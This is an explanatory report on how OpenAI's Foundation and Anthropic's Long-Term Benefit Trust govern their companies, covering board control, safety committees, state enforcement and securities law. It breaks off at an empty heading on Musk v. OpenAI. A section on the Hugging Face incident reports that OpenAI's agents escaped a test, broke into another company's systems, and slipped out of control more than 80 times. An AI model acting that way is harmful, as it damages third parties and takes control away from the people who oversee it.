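In April 2025, more than fifty California organizations petitioned Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, to halt the conversion, according to the Economic Security Project's *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025). Not For Private Gain sent both attorneys general an open letter the same month. On May 5, OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The campaigners also claim some credit, but only the attorneys general could readily have taken OpenAI to court over its charitable assets.

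The states then spent nearly six months examining the new plan. Bonta's office signed the agreement on October 27, and Jennings announced her statement of no objection the next day, when the restructuring closed.

The table draws on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | Capped-profit structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
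| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Charity's power over the business | Managed it | That of a minority stockholder | Appoints the directors and can stop releases on safety grounds |
| Control of AGI, once developed | Reserved for the charity | Not mentioned | No special right |
| OpenAI Charter | In force | Not mentioned | Company must publish it and use its principles |
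| Charity's financial interest | About 2%, according to a 2023 press report, plus all profit above the caps | About $30 billion in stock, according to press reports | 26% of the stock and a warrant |

### Who chooses and removes the company's directors

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through its Class N stock, which is separate from its 26% stake. As long as the Foundation holds that stock, only its board can appoint OpenAI Group's directors. (Anthropic also has Class N stock, but it carries no vote.)

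The company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it can sell itself or its main assets, amend the part of its charter that states the mission, issue more Class N stock, or create most kinds of new shares that carry a vote on directors. It can't change its charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm.

The Foundation isn't the only party that can remove directors. Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter also lets stockholders remove them by a two-thirds vote, though the other stockholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote for it, and they still couldn't choose the replacement. A director who kept blocking profitable releases would therefore be fairly safe from removal by the other stockholders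 while the Foundation held its stake, but less safe if it sold.

The agreement doesn't require the Foundation to keep its Class N stock. The Foundation's board decides whether to give it up, and nearly all of that board's members are also directors of the company.

### How the safety terms work

Under Delaware's PBC statute, directors balance the public benefit against stockholders' interests. On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's charter instead requires them to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

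Suppose a new model is good at breaking into computer networks, and fixing the problem would take three months and cost $2 billion in lost sales. Anthropic's directors could lawfully weigh that loss against the danger, while OpenAI Group's directors could not consider the loss to stockholders at all.

Directors could still raise many financial considerations by presenting them as serving the mission. A director could argue that revenue pays for safety research, or that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead. A court would find it hard to tell whether such an argument was sincere.

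The rule's scope is also uncertain. According to Aguilar and Bracy, the company's charter doesn't define "safety and security decisions". Under the agreement, they include everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee decides, but other cases could be disputed, such as how much computing power to give safety researchers. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule doesn't expressly cover lobbying, where a company's commercial interests may also conflict with its mission.

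The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair can't be a director of OpenAI Group but may attend all of the Group's board meetings and must get the same information as the Group's directors. The agreement has no such rule for the committee's other members.

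*Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how OpenAI decides whether to release a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can override that decision.

It is unclear whether the committee must approve every major release or can only stop one. The agreement gives it "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice", and a September 2024 board resolution sets out the committee's authority in more detail. That resolution wasn't public when Not For Private Gain wrote its assessment. OpenAI had to give Bonta's office the contract that binds the company to the approval right, but didn't have to publish it.

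The committee's authority is less explicit over experiments than over releases. It oversees safety practices in model development and deployment, so it could probably order OpenAI to isolate its test systems better. But halting a release is the strongest measure the agreement names, and a model can do damage before anyone proposes to release it.

### What the attorneys general can do if OpenAI breaks its word

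The agreement gives California information that it wouldn't routinely get from Google or Meta. Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet with Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which Delaware's PBC statute doesn't require.

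The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a transfer of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice doesn't count as filed until it contains all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal. The state can't veto a change, so if the attorney general opposed one, he would have to persuade a judge to stop it.

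The agreement contains no fines or other penalties. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where Bonta could ask a judge to order OpenAI to keep its promises. He could also argue that his promise not to object no longer holds, because he made it on condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and left out nothing material. That argument would be strongest if OpenAI had misled his office. Even then, a judge would hesitate to undo a restructuring after outside investors had put in billions of dollars, and would more likely order OpenAI to correct a particular breach.

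Not For Private Gain points to another means of enforcement, the duties of the Foundation's directors. If they kept company directors who undermined the mission, or if the safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could in principle act against the Foundation's directors as they would against those of any other charity. To prove a breach, they would need evidence of the directors' reasons, so the campaign wants the committee to keep written records of major safety decisions.

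The agreement has no end date, and neither side can end it alone. But Bonta's office and OpenAI are its only parties, so campaigners who think OpenAI has broken it can do little more than petition the attorney general.

### Was 26% a fair price?

In the restructuring, the Foundation exchanged its right to all profits above the caps, and part of its control, for stock worth about $130 billion and a warrant for more stock. Critics Aguilar and Bracy, members of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, say no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation received fair value.

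That is too strong if it means that no outsider examined the deal. The Delaware Department of Justice hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent adviser to analyze it, and one of Jennings's stated aims was fair financial treatment of the charity. But the public hasn't seen the bank's conclusion. Jennings's announcement gives no valuation by Moelis and doesn't report that the bank endorsed 26%. California's agreement is even weaker evidence, because Bonta agreed not to object in reliance on representations that included the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the charity.

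The figures in the debate often measure different things. The April 2025 petition valued the charitable assets at up to $300 billion, about what investors then thought the whole company was worth. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged the states to reject a plan to give the charity a $100 billion stake. By May 2026, the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) put the assets at no less than $180 billion, and the coalition asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation before OpenAI listed its shares.

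The stake has gained value since the deal because OpenAI's valuation has risen, but the rights the Foundation gave up would have gained value too, so the increase doesn't show whether the deal was fair. Not For Private Gain said it couldn't make a full assessment because OpenAI hadn't disclosed the size of the old caps or the full terms of the warrant.

The campaign also thinks the warrant could affect safety decisions, because its payoff depends on a tenfold rise in the share price. From the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, that rise would make the company worth about $5 trillion, not counting any new shares. A Foundation director who voted to delay a model might therefore reduce the charity's chance of a very large gain. The rule that only the mission counts doesn't remove this incentive, because a director could reason that a richer Foundation would do more for humanity.

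Other stockholders could lose a lot of money if the price were later found to be too low. If a court decided that the Foundation should have received 30%, the missing four percentage points would have been worth $20 billion at the October 2025 valuation and $34 billion at OpenAI's later valuation of $852 billion. Aguilar and Bracy warn investors that a court or regulator could order such a transfer to the Foundation.

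### The first year

The agreement required that, within a year, at least one Foundation director besides the chair of the safety committee serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano on September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

Kolter and Christiano are the only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who don't also sit on the company's board. Two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards in July. The *OpenAI Report Card*, apparently also EyesOnOpenAI's work, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. That is accurate, because the agreement sets no limit on the overlap beyond those two seats, and the nine directors on both boards can outvote the other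 two in any vote of the full Foundation board.

Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. Training may help them recognize a conflict of interest, but they still have to vote on the matter. For example, if the Foundation's board considered removing the company's directors for neglecting safety, nine of its 11 members would be voting on their own removal.

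The report card also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. The word did disappear from the mission statement on the charity's tax return. But the agreement required the mission in the charity's certificate of incorporation to stay the same through the restructuring. In October 2025, the Delaware Department of Justice described that mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. Shortening the statement on the tax return doesn't amend the certificate, so it probably didn't break the agreement, though it may indicate what OpenAI chooses to emphasize.

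OpenAI must also publish its Charter as the principles by which the company carries out the mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. An attorney in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions". Not For Private Gain agreed that it was important, but pointed out that the promise isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation.

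The *OpenAI Report Card* lists four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved in roughly two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. OpenAI dissolved the first two before the agreement. The report card also claims that the agreement requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly, but the text contains no such duty. Instead, the company must supply, without charge, the staff, research access and other resources that the Foundation reasonably requests. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

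This right could be valuable, because part-time directors can't evaluate frontier models on their own. Not For Private Gain proposed watching five indicators, one of which was whether the committee has full-time staff and outside experts. The others were directors who take their dual loyalties seriously, a new independent director with relevant expertise, a chief executive for the Foundation who is independent of the company, and better public disclosure. Christiano's appointment meets the indicator for a new independent director. But the right to resources has no effect unless the Foundation uses it, and most of the directors who would have to request them also run the company that would have to pay.

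Outsiders can't easily find out how the committee has used its power to halt releases, because OpenAI doesn't have to announce when the committee delays a model or demands a change. If the committee held a model back for two months, the public might see only a later launch date, and would have trouble telling the committee apart from one that approved everything.

### Does the Foundation really control the company?

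People who have assessed the deal mostly agree on what the Foundation is entitled to do but disagree about whether it will do it.

Jennings said in October 2025 that OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". In the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said he had secured concessions ensuring that charitable assets serve their intended purpose and that "safety will be prioritized". Both were describing terms they had just negotiated. OpenAI presents the structure as a model of mission-focused governance.

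Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. A partial counterexample is that the charity's board overrode management in 2023 by dismissing Sam Altman, but it did so because it no longer trusted him, and it reversed the decision within days.

Not For Private Gain took a position between these, calling the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but a significant downgrade from the capped-profit structure, in which the charity managed the whole business. It also warned that the power to appoint directors could backfire. If most of the Foundation's directors are really loyal to the company, the Class N stock mainly protects them from large stockholders such as Microsoft, much as founders use special shares to keep their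 jobs.

Ellen Aprill, the tax scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals would have. But she said that for directors who also sit on the company's board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She added that outsiders struggle to judge how well a company is governed because it has to publish so little.

The best evidence that the Foundation will confront management would be a decision in which it made the company give up significant revenue for safety. Until such a decision becomes public, the overlap between the boards is a good reason to doubt that the Foundation will do so, but it doesn't prove that it won't.

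### The investigations after the Hugging Face incident

California Attorney General Bonta's office was already investigating OpenAI when the company's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The office had confirmed the investigation in response to a public records request by the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, according to Aguilar and Bracy, who don't describe the investigation's subject. The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported that the coalition had asked Bonta in May whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office during the 2025 review. If OpenAI had, Bonta would no longer be bound by his promise not to object.

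California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On November 16 he sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group. In the complaint, he alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He is seeking civil penalties and a court order to stop the danger.

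The two sides disagree about how far OpenAI cooperated. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to detail all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. He also said the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

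If the state's account is correct, OpenAI may also have fallen short of the 2025 agreement, which requires it to give Bonta's office "timely information about its operations". OpenAI could reply that this duty concerns preparation for the regular meetings and doesn't cover every security incident. The meetings are also limited because OpenAI can't report what its own monitoring has missed. It says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

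The complaint's cover cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which Bonta could also have used against Meta. These laws suit this case better than the agreement does. The agreement's only general promise about risk is that OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures" to reduce it, and a company with any safety program could claim it had kept that promise. Unlike the agreement, the unfair competition law carries penalties for each violation. A nuisance order could also restrict testing directly, which the Foundation's safety committee may have had the power to do before the incident.

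Even so, the suit is evidence about how the agreement has worked. In 2025 Bonta said the concessions he had obtained would ensure safety came first. A year later he blamed the attack on an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If he is right, the mission-only rule, a safety committee with the power to halt releases and regular meetings with the state didn't change how OpenAI ran its experiments.

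Delaware's Department of Justice also served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI after the incident, Baker (2026) reported on November 2 in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. Jennings had warned a year earlier that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" for the public's benefit. These inquiries are separate from the FTC's demands and the multistate consumer investigation.

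California may be better equipped to follow up than it was in 2025. Bonta said his office was expanding its expertise through an AI oversight program, and the state told OpenAI it had an "ongoing interest" in the safety of the company's products after the restructuring, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

### What a stock market listing would change

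OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 but had not yet decided when to proceed. Aguilar and Bracy wrote in July that the company could be valued at up to $1 trillion and would be the first business controlled by a 501(c)(3) charity to go public. Their coalition asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully disclosed the risks of its governance. They argue that investors may not realize the Foundation must put the mission ahead of the share price, a constraint Google and Microsoft don't have.

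A public listing wouldn't by itself end the Foundation's control. If OpenAI issued new shares equal to a tenth of the enlarged company, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 23.4%, but its Class N stock would still let it appoint every director. An ordinary listing that didn't change the Class N rights also wouldn't appear to require 21 days' notice to California, because it isn't among the changes the agreement lists as requiring notice.

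Other stockholders could then remove a director against the Foundation's wishes somewhat more easily, because they would need about 87% of the shares the Foundation didn't own, down from 90%. If the Foundation later sold its whole stake to pay for grants, they would need only two-thirds. The Foundation could therefore weaken its hold on the company by selling its stock and giving the money away, as charities usually do with valuable stock.

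## Who controls Anthropic now that its shares are publicly traded?

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a majority of the votes on most questions put to stockholders, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) chooses a majority of the directors. The investors who bought shares in November 2026 can't outvote the founders or remove the directors the trust chose. The trust's main power is over who sits on the board, so it would normally have to act through the directors to dismiss the chief executive or stop a model's release.

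### How the trust gained its board seats

Anthropic created the trust's special stock in 2023, when it closed its Series C funding round. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company wanted its directors to have the right incentives "at key junctures", when its decisions would have consequences far beyond Anthropic. The directors the trust elects depend on the trustees for their seats, and the trustees hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) said when it announced a new trustee in July.

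The trust could at first elect only a minority of the board. Its share grew in stages, and since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. His departure left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders, so the trust no longer had a majority in practice. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For at least four months, the trust's directors could therefore have lost a vote even if they all agreed.

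Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees. Since then, the trustees have filled the seats themselves by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. Before making an appointment, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee, so management learns of appointments in advance, though the right to notice doesn't include the power to block them.

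Four of the five founding trustees have left. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson departed early in 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, and Anthropic credited them with helping to build the trust. Another founding trustee, Paul Christiano, is now a director of the OpenAI Foundation. By October, Cuéllar was no longer on the list of trustees that Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, published in Fortune. The list had four names:

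- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair and the last founding trustee, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

The fifth trustee seat was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. With four trustees in office, three must agree on any new appointment.

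### The five classes of stock

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | General matters: one vote per share, up to 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Election and removal of four directors | No |
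| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters: 50.1% of the total | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |

Only Anthropic's Class A shares trade on Nasdaq. A fund that bought 5% of them would get about 2.5% of the general vote. As Lichtenberg reported, Anthropic warned Class A holders in its filing that they generally can't affect the result of any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

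Class N shares separate ownership from voting power even more sharply. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, Zinner reported, and neither can vote those Class N shares on general matters. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an exhibit to the October filing caps Amazon's stake at 12%, so its shares may be counted differently in the two documents. If Amazon sold its shares to an unrelated buyer, they would generally become Class A shares with votes. That would dilute the votes of other Class A holders but not the founders' 50.1%.

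The founders' Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose only members at first are the seven co-founders. The share will carry 50.1% of the vote however much of their equity the co-founders give away, and each has pledged to give away 80%. Founders of most technology companies lose votes as they sell or give away stock.

The share has two limits. If most of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other stockholders would decide. The share also disappears if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days. Once the share is gone, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Staggered terms slow a takeover because an investor has to win elections in more than one year to replace the board.

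### Three decisions

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors with its Class T share, though one of those seats requires additional approval. A separate general vote elects the other three, and Founder LLC can fill all three by itself if most of the founders agree.

If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei, they couldn't dismiss him themselves. The cover page of the prospectus in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes no special vote on the chief executive, so the ordinary Delaware rule would apply, and a majority of the board could remove him. The trust's four directors could do that without any of the other three. If one of the four refused, the trustees could try to replace that director, but they couldn't dictate anyone's vote, because directors owe their duties to the company, not to whoever elected them.

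If a vacancy left only three trust directors in office, the board could tie on a motion to dismiss Amodei as chief executive, and a tied motion would fail. Even if the motion passed, he would probably keep his seat on the board, because the founders' votes elect the directors whom the trust doesn't elect.

It is less clear who can halt a release. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether to proceed with a model that had reached a danger threshold. They had to inform the board and the trust before acting. The board can overrule executives on any business decision, including a launch. It also has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White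 House official. The trust elected both of them.

Accounts differ on whether the trustees could stop a release themselves. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust can block important company decisions. But loops, who read the charter then in force, described a weaker right to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Notice would give the trustees time to lobby their directors or replace them. If loops is correct, trustees who learned on Monday of a dangerous launch planned for Friday would have to win over four directors in four days. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release on its own.

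### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' help. They would have to change the rules that give the trust its power. The founders' general vote isn't enough, because the Class T share elects its directors separately.

The original rules allowed such a change in three ways, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023):

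- by agreement between the trustees and the stockholders
- by agreement between the trustees and the directors, but only until the trust could elect a majority of the board
- by a supermajority of stockholders, without the trustees' consent

The second route was meant for the trust's early years. The third was what its designers called "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. Anthropic said in 2023 that the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained seats, but it didn't publish the figure. The charter that loops examined in October 2026 contained no override. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. loops therefore inferred that any failsafe had to be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public.

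The listing could make an old-style failsafe much easier for the founders to use. If the threshold were two-thirds of the general vote and the Class F share counted toward it, the founders would start with 50.1%, which they did not have before the listing. They would then need about a third of the Class A votes, some of which they already own. At a threshold of 85%, they would need about 70% of the Class A votes.

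Any say employees have over the trust would come through Class E stock, which pays nothing and votes only on a few matters. Such a class must exist for some specific purpose, and approving changes to the trust would be an obvious one. If the rules require approval from both Class F and Class E, then Mowshowitz is right, and four founders and enough of the staff could remove the main check on the founders without any outside investor's approval. The claim fails if Class E has no vote on the trust. A separate employee vote could also protect the trust by stopping the founders from acting alone. That protection would depend on the staff's willingness to oppose the founders, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with Sam Altman when the board dismissed him in 2023.

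### Who could take the trustees to court?

The trust's designers wrote in 2023 that the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, quoted this passage and objected that outsiders couldn't tell what it meant.

Neither Anthropic nor its stockholders are well placed to defend the public by suing the trustees. Anthropic's board would decide whether the company sued, and the trustees elect most of that board. Stockholders lose money when a launch is delayed, so they have more reason to sue trustees for being too cautious than for being too lax. A member of the public who thought the trustees had ignored a dangerous model would have no obvious legal claim against them.

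Delaware's attorney general supervises charitable trusts, but the LTBT is probably not one. Trust law generally reserves charitable status for trusts that serve the public and not private investors, and the LTBT exists to see that Anthropic balances its public purpose with its stockholders' financial interests. An attorney general could argue that the company's stated purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity, is a public one, but the point appears untested. An attorney general would also have less to protect than at OpenAI, because the LTBT's Class T share carries no right to money, while OpenAI's Foundation owns stock worth many billions of dollars.

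Delaware recognizes trusts that serve a noncharitable purpose, and a court can appoint someone to enforce such a trust if its documents name no one. The LTBT's agreement already names enforcers, so a judge would have little reason to appoint another to act for the public.

### The case for the structure, and the case against it

Anthropic argues that people without a financial interest should choose most of the board, and that people committed to the mission should control most of the rest. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which republished a Reuters report, the filing calls the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". If investors held the general vote, they could elect three directors who opposed costly safety work and might gather the votes to change the charter.

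Founder control is also common. Lichtenberg cited figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with such structures have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Those returns may reassure investors, but they are not evidence that founders with secure control take fewer risks with other people's safety.

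The founders also have a financial interest. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. After giving away 80%, each would have about $4 billion in Anthropic stock. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo.

Critics of the trust doubt it is equipped to judge AI safety. Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise. The four trustees in October were distinguished in global health, national security, economics and physics, but none, unlike Christiano, was known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz wrote that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That could matter a great deal after the founders leave, because he expects the trust to run the company then. The trustees choose their own successors, so outsiders cannot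 vote in trustees with more AI safety expertise.

Anthropic also disclosed much of this late. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* revealed in August that the founders would get extra votes, and its *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that the company was asking existing stockholders to approve the plan. For three years, the public also had little way to check the strength of the trust, Anthropic's best-known safeguard. On October 22, four days before Anthropic published its prospectus, Bilanz still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. loops had urged Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a related voting agreement, which might bind the trust to choose directors in certain ways.

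The legal scholar Kevin Frazier discussed the filing with Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026), a podcast that presented it as an "experiment in corporate governance". Tallarita's earlier paper with Lucian Bebchuk, *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), gives a reason for skepticism. It argues that corporate leaders rarely protect other groups at stockholders' expense, because their own pay and careers depend on stockholders. The LTBT partly answers that argument, since disinterested trustees decide whether four of the directors keep their seats, but it doesn't change the incentives of executives who own billions of dollars in stock.

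Voting control also doesn't remove Anthropic's need for money. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected the company to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burned billions of dollars. Zinner put its proceeds from the offering and a private stock sale at about $117 billion. About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments, mostly for computing, falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. At that rate, the new money would last about 20 months without any revenue. If Anthropic delayed a major model and its share price fell, its next round of funding would cost more.

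Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft all bought Class N stock in the private sale, and all supply Anthropic with chips or computing power, directly or through partners. Suppliers can also influence Anthropic through their contracts, which cover matters such as when it can draw on promised financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner found no sign that any supplier had used these rights to pressure the company, but OpenAI's board found in 2023 that a supplier of computing power can have a lot of influence in a crisis.

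### What securities law adds

Anthropic now has to tell investors things it could once keep private. Federal rules require a listed company to describe its main risks, its directors and its largest stockholders. It must also file its charter and report certain events within four business days, including a director's resignation and a change to the charter. If Anthropic had been listed in May, it would have had to report Kreps's departure within that time. The rule covers directors and senior officers, so a trustee's departure alone wouldn't require a report, even though the trustees choose most of the board.

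Unlike most companies listed on Nasdaq, Anthropic doesn't need an independent nominating committee, because it counts as a "controlled company". KSL attributes that status to the trust's power over the board. Anthropic presents that power as a check on management, but the resulting exemption removes one of the market's usual checks and allows Daniela Amodei to serve on the nominating committee.

Securities law can make a company pay heavily for a false statement about safety. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought stock in an offering can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Suppose the filing described a safety test that Anthropic had never run, and the stock fell from $83 to $63 when this became known. Buyers could claim up to $20 a share. For the roughly 980 million shares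 in the initial public offering, the total would be almost $20 billion, thousands of times the maximum fine for a violation of California's SB 53. Anthropic could reduce that amount by showing that something else caused part of the fall.

Investors suing over statements made after the listing usually have to prove that the company lied knowingly or recklessly. Those statements could include claims in the annual mission report that Anthropic has promised to publish. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures the company's progress under five headings, starting with solving the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with a commentary from the trust. Unlike the statement that Delaware law requires, this report is public, so outsiders can check its specific claims. The trustees can also use it each year to disagree publicly with management.

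But these laws punish false statements, not dangerous conduct. A company can protect itself by warning investors, and Anthropic's filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thought the filing still played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, in order to sound like a normal business. An investor who lost money after a disaster might argue the same in court, and Anthropic would point to the warning. If the investor won, the court would award damages to people who had bought the stock, but it wouldn't compensate the disaster's other victims or order Anthropic to withdraw the model.

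## How have disputes over mission-bound companies ended in court and before regulators?

Private parties who sued to protect a company's mission have mostly lost, usually before any court decided whether the company had abandoned it. Public officials have achieved more, but they mainly obtained money for charity rather than a say in how the business operates. The table compares four disputes.

| Company | The promise | Who took action | Legal right they relied on | Result |
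|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To stay a nonprofit and open its technology to the public, according to Elon Musk | Musk, a donor and co-founder | A donor's interest in a charitable trust | Dismissed as too late, May 2026 |
| Craigslist | To serve its users before profit | eBay, a stockholder that opposed the founders' defenses | Directors' duties to stockholders | eBay defeated two of the three defenses, 2010 |
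| Ben & Jerry's | To leave its social mission to an independent board | The independent directors and the Ben & Jerry's Foundation | The 2000 merger agreement | Most claims dismissed, August 2026 |
| Blue Cross of California | To use its assets for the public's benefit | State regulators | Power over health plans and charitable assets | More than $3 billion for two foundations, 1996 |

### Who can sue over a charity's purpose?

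Members of the public usually can't sue a charity for abandoning its purpose. In California, only the attorney general could do so until 1964, when the state's supreme court decided *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*. A minority of the college's trustees had sued the majority for diverting the college from its purpose. The court let the suit proceed, partly because the attorney general could not realistically police every charity alone. It also reasoned that trustees are few and already responsible for a charity's affairs, so their suits would not expose charities to harassment by strangers.

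A California appeals court recognized a similar right for donors in 2005. A foundation had endowed a chair in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, subject to conditions, and claimed that UCLA had failed to hire anyone qualified to fill it. The court let the foundation sue. The conditions mattered because a gift for a specific purpose can create a trust that the donor can enforce, while a gift for a charity's general purposes does not.

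Musk's suit against OpenAI tested how far donors' rights extend. He gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, much of it through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, but can still recommend which charities receive it. OpenAI argued that Musk had lost his right to sue when he gave up ownership. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers disagreed in January 2026 (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). She thought OpenAI's position would make a large share of charitable gifts much harder to enforce. Other courts don't have to follow her ruling, because she is a federal trial judge interpreting state law.

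Even a donor with standing can't bring every kind of claim. Under California law, only the attorney general, a current director or a minimum number of members can sue to remove a charity's director. The rules on self-dealing by directors are similar, but they also let officers and anyone the attorney general authorizes sue. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) rejected a self-dealing claim by Musk and Shivon Zilis, another former OpenAI director, because both had left the organization. They had asked the attorney general for authorization but received no answer.

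### Musk v. OpenAI

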